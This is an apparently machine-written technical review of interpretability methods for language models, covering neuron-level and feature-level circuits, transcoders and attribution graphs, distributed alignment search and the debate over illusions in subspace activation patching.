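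That distinction affects how much weight to give the influential result in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran about 625,000 sentences from four datasets through BERT, an earlier language model, and looked at the ten sentences in each dataset that most activated a given neuron. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events. Those from a collection of novels described people taking documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of pockets and briefcases. Looking at only one dataset would have led to a confident but misleading interpretation of the neuron.

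The annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the top-ten lists for neurons, but in only 14% of random lists of ten sentences. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to two properties. Each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the furthest points in any direction lie in different regions for different datasets. Similar sentences also sit close together, so those furthest points tend to resemble each other even if the direction has no particular meaning.

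They did find some directions with a consistent meaning. For about 27% of neuron-word pairs, the word's frequency steadily rose or fell as the neuron's activation increased within one dataset. For 1.9%, this held in all four datasets, which is a small share but far more than chance would produce.

However, these "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of BERT's final output vector, not hidden units of an MLP layer. There is little reason to expect them to mean anything individually, and random directions produced patterns just as often (82%). So the experiment is weak evidence against MLP neurons, though the warning about method applies to any unit. The role that researchers infer from a unit's top examples in one dataset may not be its role in another, even if the model is unchanged.

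### Features from a second network

If features don't line up with neurons, researchers can learn their directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Given an activation vector x, the SAE computes a much longer list of feature activations:

$$f = g\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

where g is a nonlinearity, usually a ReLU. It then rebuilds x from these, using one learned direction per feature. A penalty on their total activation keeps most of them at zero on any token.

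SAE features are often easy to interpret, but it is hard to trace circuits through them because a typical feature combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Patching can measure how much a feature before the MLP layer affects one after it, but only on the prompt at hand, so the result may not transfer to other prompts. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of an early feature for Polish surnames that activates some later feature. A researcher who patches on one prompt can't tell whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do.

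Their alternative, the transcoder, imitates the whole MLP layer instead of rebuilding a single activation. It takes the layer's input and learns to produce the layer's output by way of a wide, sparse set of features. It minimises

$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \|z(x)\|_1$$

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output, z(x) lists its feature activations, and λ sets how strongly to favour sparsity. Each feature has an encoder vector e, which determines when it activates, and a decoder vector d, which it writes. The direct contribution of an early feature i to a later feature j at the same token is then

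$$z_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

Only the first factor depends on the prompt. The second is a fixed connection that researchers can compute from the weights alone. For one feature in GPT-2 small, researchers used only the weights to find the tokens with the strongest direct effect, which included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", pieces of mostly Polish surnames.

This gives a simple explanation of how a circuit could fail to transfer even though the model's connections stay the same. New prompts activate different features, so the computation uses different connections. Path patching measures something closer to the product of the two factors, and a researcher can't tell from the product alone whether a connection is missing or just not used on those prompts. (If the early feature acts through an attention head, how much the head attends to the feature's position is another factor that depends on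 the prompt.) But the fixed connections are the transcoder's, so they describe the model only as well as the transcoder approximates it, and the approximation may be poor on text unlike the transcoder's training data.

Transcoder features are at least as easy to interpret as SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues blindly compared 50 features of each kind from Pythia-410M and judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable.

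### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed this into a method for tracing the computation behind one prediction. They argue that whole heads and MLP layers play many unrelated roles across the data, so researchers need finer units. They use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. One feature can then replace a chain of near-copies in successive layers, which makes the resulting circuits much simpler.

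They replace the model's MLP layers with the transcoder and, for the prompt under study, do three more things:

1. They freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation factors at the values they had in the real model.
2. They add back the transcoder's error at each layer, so that the output matches the real model's exactly.
3. They draw a graph of the active features, input tokens, errors and possible outputs, with each edge weighted by its direct linear effect, and prune the unimportant parts.

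With the default settings, pruning removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

In one example, an 18-layer model must complete the made-up acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph contains a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path goes through features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, and then through features that promote "DAG". Other features indicate that the text is in an acronym and that the N is already there. Naming attention heads or MLP layers would give far less detail.

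Ameisen and colleagues also report that, without the error corrections, their largest transcoder for the 18-layer model reproduced the model's top prediction on only 50% of test prompts. This was a hard test because they excluded predictions that the model got wrong or made with more than 80% confidence. The corrections make the outputs match on the chosen prompt, but the two models may still use different mechanisms. To check the mechanism, Ameisen and colleagues pushed activations along feature directions, and the results were mostly consistent with the graphs' predictions. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph can show what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. This is presumably why the word "National" has almost no influence in the acronym graph.

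The main limitation for questions about transfer is that each graph describes one prompt. The transcoder's fixed weights could in principle describe the mechanism across prompts, but Ameisen and colleagues found them harder to interpret than the graphs because they include connections between features that interfere with each other. They did use the fixed weights to explain the addition of small numbers.

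A deeper worry is that the features may not belong to the model at all. Barez and colleagues list known problems with SAEs. A larger dictionary can split one feature into several narrower ones. A specific feature can absorb part of a general one, so that the general feature fails to activate on inputs where it should. Retraining the same autoencoder from a different random seed can also give different features. This makes it hard to call a feature a unit of computation, since two researchers studying the same model can end up with different units. Neurons don't have this problem because everyone who downloads the model gets the same ones.

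### Circuits built from neurons

For several years, circuit researchers seldom compared neurons fairly with learned features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier studies used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output as the "neurons". The layer has already mixed its neurons together by that point, so the output's axes have no special meaning. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations of the hidden units.

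One study compared hidden-unit activations with output coordinates as the units inside MLP layers. It tested both on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, with 300 training pairs and 40 held-out pairs for each of four sentence templates. It ranked the units by estimated effect, kept the top ones and replaced the rest with average activations. A circuit counted as good if it was faithful and ablating it destroyed the behaviour. Circuits built from hidden-unit activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits built from output coordinates.

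SAE features still did slightly better than neurons. Arora and colleagues closed this gap by searching for circuits with RelP instead of integrated gradients, the technique behind EAP-IG. RelP replaces each nonlinearity with a linear function that gives the same value on the current input, then takes one gradient through the result. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores, which matched the SAE circuits. So part of the earlier case against neurons came from a noisy search. The comparison covers only one simple grammatical task and one family of ready-made SAEs for this model, and it doesn't measure transfer, because the held-out sentences come from the same templates. Further results from two Gemma models did agree with it.

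The paper's second experiment is more useful for thinking about transfer. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, which requires going from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The automatic search returned 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Scaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, in ways that fit the labels. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name another state's capital.

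They then took the most important "say a capital" neuron and scaled it on all 50 questions in the dataset, which covered other cities and states. In most cases, scaling this one neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state. The circuit for Dallas therefore has at least one neuron that keeps its role across the task, and others that would be useless for a question about another state. With units this small, a circuit can fail to transfer even when every neuron in it keeps its role. In a graph of heads and whole layers, the same computations might look like a single circuit that transfers well.

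Arora and colleagues admit that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Even with descriptions, the neurons still need to be grouped.

### How many jobs a neuron has

The existence of small circuits doesn't settle whether each neuron has one role. Cammarata argues that most do, and that the field misread its early evidence for superposition. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image model where a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no published second example. Almost none of the neurons in that model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary architectural improvements, with the same model size and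 training data.

On this account, most apparent polysemanticity comes from a neuron's original job extending to related inputs. One neuron began by detecting "iy", extended to "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call it polysemantic. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

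Cammarata acknowledges that these numbers depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The 90% is a rough estimate from an informal essay, so it is weak evidence on its own.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, has proper measurements. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B for the interpretability company Goodfire. In this mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer contains many small MLPs called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. For every token and layer, Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and zeroed the others. Removing these 92.2% of activations raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 2.9%.

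To find out how many roles a neuron has, Tigges and colleagues examined more than the texts that activate it. Each time the neuron fired, they traced its subcircuit, meaning the earlier neurons that drove it and the later neurons that used its output. They then clustered the subcircuits into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that was overwhelmingly more important than the others. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

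Modes are a good way to define a neuron's role when studying transfer, because they are based on what the neuron does in the network, and two texts that look unrelated can share a mode. But a neuron with two modes has no single role that holds on all prompts. A dataset that never mentions tornadoes also would not reveal that the Colorado neuron has another mode.

Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron, and tested the descriptions in three ways:

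- A judge model used them to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text. This is a fairly easy test, since random text is usually about something else.
- Simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description undid 73% of the damage from ablating it, as a share of the most that the method could have undone.
- The agents wrote new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is impressive, because it required the description to work outside the examples behind it.

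The descriptions work best for a neuron's strongest activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%, which also account for most of its effect. But a description that ignores weak activations could still miss many small contributions that add up.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that something like superposition happens in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons. The argument is that the residual stream needs compression more, and that superposition in both places would add too much noise, which the network would have to use capacity to correct. If that's right, neurons could be good units inside MLP layers, while we would still need learned directions for the vectors that pass between layers.

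### What a neuron writes and what makes it fire

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) interpret a neuron by the vector it adds to the residual stream. They suggest this is a better approach than summarising the text that makes the neuron fire, as most earlier descriptions do.

The main example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It adds "John" both when the model has to name the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it has to name the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks highly polysemantic when judged by its inputs, and the automated description of when it activates doesn't mention John, but its output has one simple function.

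Shone and Dunlap read neurons' outputs with the J-lens, which translates a direction inside the model into the words it tends to promote. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. A researcher tracing circuits can therefore compare the outputs of neurons in different layers without translating between coordinate systems.

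A neuron's output vector never changes, so its output naturally looks more stable than its inputs. It is still unclear whether later components always use the vector in the same way. The J-lens alone can't settle this because it averages the model's sensitivity over many token positions, which gives only a typical effect. The average can also be noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions corrupt it, and that an improved version works better mostly because it discards them. Shone and Dunlap's experiments are therefore important because they switch neurons off and test the effect in the model itself.

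The "John" neuron also shows how a circuit can fail to transfer without any change in what its parts write. If a researcher uses path patching on questions about Gospel authors, the circuit will include this neuron and the earlier components that carry information about the New Testament. On questions about password tools, the neuron still adds "John", but other components presumably activate it. The two circuits would share the neuron and its connection to the output, but few of the edges leading into it. The Gospel circuit would probably do badly on the password questions, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that the neuron had changed its role.

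The earlier *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) relied on the same asymmetry. It studied neurons that each promote a particular next token, and argued that they are less vulnerable to Bolukbasi and colleagues' illusion because their role doesn't depend on the topic. The evidence for this is modest: the prompts that most activated each neuron came from at least two different parts of The Pile. The paper also acknowledges that the illusion could still affect a neuron whose strongest activations occur in only one kind of text.

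Facts, however, seldom depend on one neuron. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, though most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on, and tests neurons for both detecting harmful text and steering the model's behaviour. As detectors, neurons beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, their output vectors worked about as well as trained methods. This fits the idea that what a neuron writes is easier to rely on than what makes it fire, although the two comparisons use different tasks and baselines.

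### Larger models and other kinds of text

The Goodfire result comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on LessWrong, tested whether it holds more widely, using 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons the model had to keep on each token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, with the share falling from 37.9% to 21.5% in Google's Gemma 3 family. But larger models also have many more neurons, so the number needed rose with size in every family of ordinary (dense) models.

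| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

For a person trying to understand a prediction, the number of neurons matters more than the percentage. These figures don't contradict Arora and colleagues' circuits of about 200 neurons. Those circuits only had to account for a preference between a singular and a plural verb, and the remaining neurons stayed at their average values. The neurons in the table have to support the model's full prediction, with everything else set to zero. Path patching is used for the narrower kind of question, so its circuits can stay small even in a large model, but they leave out most of what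 the model is doing.

inneratom-ai also found that the Goodfire figure flatters the model somewhat. Tigges and colleagues left untouched the "shared expert", which processes every token. Counting its neurons, their test kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together brings the requirement down to 12%, which is still sparse.

Some of the neatness may also come from the router. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked very selective on the tokens the router sent them. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. So much of the selectivity in those two models seems to come from sorting the tokens rather than from anything special about the neurons. inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less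 on the token.

None of these measurements can rule out a version of Bolukbasi and colleagues' problem. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that the Goodfire results depend on the prompts and documents used to obtain them, and that an explanation should predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations. testingthewaters asks for tests on gibberish, system prompts, jailbreaks, odd tokens that make models misbehave, and random patterns that a model must learn within the prompt.

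This is a reasonable demand, particularly for the 2.9% figure. An average over ordinary text can stay low even if the model does much worse on a rare kind of prompt, and a neuron's rare mode may matter only on such prompts. But the same objection applies to learned features, perhaps with more force, because the text used to train an SAE or a transcoder also helps determine which features exist, while the dataset used to study a neuron affects only how researchers interpret it.

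## Subspaces as units, and when patching them misleads

If a network represents a variable along a direction that mixes many neurons, researchers have to find that direction before they can patch it. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for such directions.

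### Variables that no single neuron holds

Geiger and colleagues give a small example in which patching neurons leads to the wrong conclusion. A network has to output "true" only if both of its inputs, x₁ and x₂, are 1. It has two hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2 \qquad\qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

The output is "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. The sum is 1.88 when both inputs are 1 and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the network is always right.

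Suppose a researcher thinks that h₁ stores the first input and h₂ the second. To test this, they run the network on (0, 1) but replace h₁ with its value from a run on (1, 1). If the hypothesis is right, the network should act as if both inputs were 1 and output "true". But h₁ rises only from −0.34 to 0.60, which makes the sum 1.54, and the output is still "false".

The hidden layer is the pair of inputs rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating it back gives x₁ as the first coordinate and x₂ as the second, and swapping only the first coordinate gives 1.88 and "true". So the network keeps its two inputs separate, but it spreads each one over both neurons.

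### How distributed alignment search works

In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so DAS learns it:

1. Choose an algorithm that the network might be using, and one of its variables, such as whether the first two items in a list are equal.
2. Choose where to look (usually one layer at one token position) and how many dimensions, k, the variable may take up.
3. Run the network on two inputs, a base and a source. Rotate both activations with a matrix R, replace the first k coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotate the result back, and finish the base run from there.
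4. Make the same swap in the algorithm, by computing its answer for the base with the chosen variable set to its value for the source.
5. Use gradient descent to adjust R so that the network's answers match the algorithm's over many pairs of inputs. The network's own weights do not change.

"Interchange intervention" is another name for activation patching, and step 3 is the distributed version of it. If the columns of V are k perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the chosen subspace, the patched activation is

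$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{base}} + VV^\top (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

For a single direction v, this becomes

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{base}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}})\,v$$

Patching an activation along a direction v changes how far it extends along v and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. Patching one neuron is the special case where v lies along that neuron's axis, and patching a whole component is the case where the patched subspace covers every dimension.

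The score is interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. Agreement under swaps is a stricter standard than getting the right answers on ordinary inputs, which many different algorithms could do.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on small networks that classify whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. The correct answer is true for (A, A, B, B), where both pairs match, and for (A, B, C, D), where neither does, but false for (A, B, C, C), where only one does. The natural algorithm is to work out whether each pair matches and then compare the two results. In the first hidden layer, DAS found subspaces for these two variables with an accuracy of up to 1.00, while a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached only 0.60. Guessing would give about 0.5. These figures are the best of three runs and come from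 the training data, which favours DAS because DAS has far more freedom to fit. By the third layer, however, the accuracy of DAS was close to chance.

A subspace may not represent what it appears to, even when it scores perfectly. In a second experiment, the language model BERT had to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. DAS found a subspace that seemed to encode whether one word implies the other, again with an accuracy of 1.00. Geiger and colleagues then split this subspace into two parts that encoded the identities of the two words, with an accuracy of up to 0.98. The model was storing the words, and presumably computed the relation between them later. The same kind of split failed on the network that compared pairs, where the subspace did seem to encode the relation itself.

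Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks, which perform at chance. DAS could not raise the accuracy when the hidden layer was small, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. They take the experiment as a sign that DAS cannot construct entirely new behaviour from random structure. The small-layer result supports this reading, but the large-layer result suggests that a search through a large enough space can find a subspace that appears to work in a network that has learned nothing.

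### A patch that works for the wrong reason

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a patch in a trained model can have exactly the intended effect even when the model doesn't normally use the patched direction for the task. They call this an interpretability illusion.

Their toy network takes a number x, computes the hidden layer h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The three neurons have very different roles:

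- h₃ carries x to the output.
- h₁ also equals x, but the output ignores it. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction causally disconnected.
- h₂ could change the output, but it is 0 on every input. They call it dormant.

Now take the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the disconnected neuron with the dormant one, and patch it from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The source activation is (5, 0, 5) and extends 5/√2 along v. The base activation is (1, 0, 1) and extends 1/√2. So

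$$h_{\text{patched}} = (1,0,1) + \frac{4}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{(1,1,0)}{\sqrt2} = (1,0,1) + (2,2,0) = (3,2,1)$$

The output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the network had received x = 5. Patching h₃, the neuron that really carries x, gives (1, 0, 5) and the same output. Interchange-intervention accuracy would therefore be perfect for both directions.

The patch changes the output because h₁ differs between the two runs and v has components along both h₁ and h₂. Patching along v therefore adds half of the difference to h₂, which is normally inactive but affects the output. Patching h₁ and h₂ completely gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1. So patching part of a component can have a large effect even when patching the whole component has none.

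In general, suppose v combines a disconnected direction d and a dormant direction s at an angle α, so that v = d cos α + s sin α. The patch then moves the activation along s by

$$\cos\alpha \,\sin\alpha \; d\cdot(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

The product cos α sin α is largest at 45 degrees, where it equals ½. In the toy network, that gives ½ × 4 = 2. DAS optimises only for the effect on the output, so if it exploits a pair of directions like this, it should settle on a roughly equal mix of the two.

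### One MLP direction in the IOI task

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification. The S-Inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 send the Name Movers in later layers a position signal, which encodes whether the repeated name came first or second. The layer 8 MLP sits between these groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little to the task, so it would be suspicious if DAS found the position signal there.

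They trained DAS to find one direction among that layer's neurons and another in the residual stream just after the layer. They then patched between prompts that differ only in the order of the names, to try to make the model predict the wrong name. A loss of more than 100% of the logit difference means the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

| Patched activation | Logit difference lost | Answers flipped |
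|---|---|---|
| All neurons in MLP layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the Name Movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the MLP direction removes almost half of the logit difference, while patching the whole layer slightly helps the model. Most of the effect also disappears without the disconnected part of the direction, even though that part cannot affect the output by itself. The toy network shows the same pattern. The two parts of the direction have similar lengths (0.65 and 0.75), close to the equal mix that the formula predicts. An earlier post by the same researchers, *An Interpretability Illusion for Activation Patching* (2023),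 reports that patching both parts as a two-dimensional subspace also removes the effect, as patching both h₁ and h₂ does in the toy network.

Makelov and colleagues tested the direction on prompts whose names, objects, places and sentence template were absent from training, so it was not simply overfitted to the training prompts. They also found the illusion with 100-dimensional subspaces, which rules out the explanation that one dimension was too few to capture what the layer was doing.

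The most convincing check used DAS to find a direction in the neurons of an MLP layer with random weights, then added the change caused by patching that direction to the real layer's output. This had an even larger effect than patching the direction found in the trained layer. A random layer has learned nothing about names, so the effect seems to depend on where the layer sits and very little on what it computes.

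They expect the same problem in any unused MLP layer that sits between two components that communicate through the residual stream. Such a layer has both of the ingredients:

- A disconnected direction that follows the variable. The layer reads the residual stream, so its neurons pick up much of the information there, whether or not the layer uses it. In GPT-2 small, the layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on its output.
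- A dormant direction that could write the variable. The layer's output weights can produce any direction in the residual stream, including the one that later heads read.

The post tested part of this argument by using linear regression to predict random residual-stream directions from the neurons' activations, which explained about 71% of the variance on average. DAS also had a larger effect when it could use more of the layer's neurons, which fits Geiger and colleagues' result on oversized random networks.

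### Why the residual stream is safer

The residual-stream direction passed the same tests. Removing the part that the Name Movers do not read only reduced its effect from 140.7% to 127.5%. Its cosine similarity with the direction that most strongly shifts the Name Movers' attention between the two names was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The S-Inhibition heads write to it, and path patching showed that its effect on the output goes largely through the Name Movers and their backups. This evidence is much stronger than a successful patch alone because it connects the direction to the components that write to it and read it.

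In the conference version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) call patching subspaces of the residual stream "safer and less prone to illusions". Everything that earlier layers have contributed at a token position passes through the residual stream, so no signal at that position can bypass the patch. The position signal can, however, bypass an MLP layer. They recommend searching for subspaces in bottlenecks like the residual stream and checking the mechanism as well as the final output.

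Following this advice makes it harder to tell which parts of a model produce a piece of information, because a direction in the residual stream shows only that the information is available after a given layer. Finding the components that put it there takes further experiments. The test for disconnected parts is also less clear-cut in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues found no direction there that leaves every later component unaffected, so they had to count only what the three Name Movers' queries could read.

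### Facts and fact editing

The illusion was stronger in factual recall. Makelov and colleagues took 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL knew and trained a DAS direction for each pair. For example, patching from a prompt about the Colosseum would make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". They found directions in MLP layers that could change the answer, but the effect vanished when they removed the disconnected part of the direction. Patching all the layer's neurons also did almost nothing.

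This may explain a puzzle about editing facts. A method called ROME changes a fact by adding a correction to one MLP layer's output weights:

$$W' = W + ab^\top$$

The edited layer adds a to the residual stream in proportion to the neurons' activity along b. Earlier research found that these edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Patching a single direction is very similar, since it also adds a fixed vector to the layer's output, in an amount that depends on the activity along one direction. Makelov and colleagues closely reproduced ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL with a modified version of subspace patching. Without the disconnected part, the reproduced edits had almost no effect.

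An edit can therefore succeed by activating a pathway that the model normally doesn't use. This is fine if the goal is only to change the model's answer, but a successful edit is poor evidence that the model stores the fact in the edited layer.

### Whether "illusion" is the right word

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion". They think Makelov and colleagues discovered something real about how networks spread information over neurons. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, so the two sides are closer than the titles suggest.

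Their main argument concerns the test that removes a direction's disconnected part. They apply it to h₃ in the toy network, which is supposed to be the correct answer. The output, 2h₂ + h₃, depends only on the direction (0, 2, 1). The part of h₃'s direction that affects the output is therefore (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the rest is disconnected. Patching along (0, 0.4, 0.2) from x = 5 into x = 1 gives an output of only 1.8, so h₃ would also count as an illusion under this test.

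However, the 1.8 comes from patching with a vector shorter than length 1. Makelov and colleagues first rescale the vector to length 1. The patch then gives 5, so h₃ passes. (Wu and colleagues mention the rescaling in a footnote, but wrongly say that it would make h₃ look worse.) But in the toy network, the rescaled test can't distinguish h₃ from the illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, because both pass. Only one direction can affect the output, so after rescaling, patching either one uses the same vector. The test is more informative in a real MLP layer, where 768 dimensions can affect the output.

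Wu and colleagues' general point is more convincing. Activations naturally vary along directions that the next step ignores, so even a faithful direction will usually have a disconnected part. Finding such a part therefore doesn't show that a direction is spurious. The evidence against the MLP direction is how much it depends on its disconnected part, together with the results for the whole layer and for random weights.

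They also criticise the evidence from real models. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they consider a null result. The logit measure can show a large effect even when behaviour doesn't change. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model loses about half of its logit difference but still gives the same answer. For factual recall, they object that each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it might only copy the source prompt's answer and probably wouldn't work on other facts.

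Makelov and colleagues answered the point about flipped answers in their original paper, before the reply came out. They argue that circuits often share a signal among several components, so one component can matter a lot without being able to flip the answer alone. Three components that each removed half of the logit difference would together flip the answer reliably. This seems right for IOI, where four S-Inhibition heads write the position signal. On factual recall, Makelov and colleagues partly agree with the critics, saying in the conference version that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits to a small dataset.

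Wu and colleagues' own IOI experiments show why the choice of measure matters. They confirmed that DAS finds the position signal in the residual stream after layer 8 (70% accuracy) but hardly at all in the MLP neurons (4%). They then searched layer 8's heads one at a time, and every head scored 0%. Heads 8.6 and 8.10, the layer's two S-Inhibition heads, had the largest effect when left out, but together they scored less than 20%. They conclude that the signal is spread over all of the layer's heads.

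The 0% scores are weak evidence for this, because a head that carries part of the signal, but not enough to flip the answer, also scores 0% on interchange-intervention accuracy. The pair's score is more informative because the layer's whole attention output scored about 48%, which means the other heads probably contribute something. If so, a group of heads carries the position variable, and the usual circuit diagram omits some of them.

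### The verdict depends on the choice of units

There is a deeper reason why the two sides can disagree about the same patch. The toy network's output can also be written as

$$2h_2 + h_3 = (h_1 + h_2) - (h_1 - h_2) + h_3 = x - x + x$$

In this description, the network copies x along three routes, two of which cancel out. The "illusory" direction h₁ + h₂ is one of these routes, and patching it breaks the cancellation. Wu and colleagues consider this a legitimate account of what the network computes. Makelov and colleagues also show that the hidden layer's coordinates can be rotated so that the illusory direction carries x, while the other two axes are disconnected and dormant. The network's input–output behaviour gives no reason to prefer either set of coordinates.

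Makelov and colleagues prefer the simpler description of the IOI circuit, in which the MLP layer plays no meaningful part. The other description requires every unused MLP layer along the route to contain a pair of strong signals that cancel almost exactly, which they consider unlikely. The result with random weights supports their view, because training cannot have put a meaningful pair of signals in a random layer.

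*An Interpretability Illusion for Activation Patching* acknowledges that its argument treats heads and MLP layers as meaningful boundaries. The direction in MLP layer 8 looks spurious partly because patching it makes that layer write something it normally doesn't. The paper notes that if the MLP layer and the S-Inhibition heads were grouped as a single unit, the patch would no longer push that unit's output outside its normal range. It defends the usual boundaries with evidence that heads and MLP layers do different kinds of work, such as moving words around and recalling facts. This evidence gives good reason to keep heads and MLP layers separate, but much less reason to think that each individual head is a unit of computation.

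Subspace experiments are therefore not completely independent of heads and neurons, because researchers still use these components to decide which subspaces to trust. A reply in the post's comments adds that the illusion is most worrying when researchers learn arbitrary directions, and less so when they go through a fixed list of neurons or SAE features. Testing neurons one at a time correctly picks out h₃ from the three in the toy network, but it misses real variables in Geiger and colleagues' rotated network.

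### Activations that the model never produces

Patching often creates activations that the model would never produce by itself, as when a patch activates a dormant direction. Researchers then have to interpret how the model reacts to them. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls these activations divergent representations and shows that they are hard to avoid.

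Suppose the natural activations for one kind of input fill a disc of radius r around the origin. A researcher takes the first coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r). Both points are natural, but the combination (r, r) is about 1.41r from the centre, outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that some combination will fall outside any shape except a box aligned with the axes. Ordinary neuron patching therefore has this problem too, and head patching probably does as well, since a head's new output may be natural on its own but never occur alongside the other heads' outputs.

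Grant and colleagues also measured the problem in three common methods: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstructions, and a version of DAS that learns the size of the subspace. In all three, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other. They stress that this doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong.

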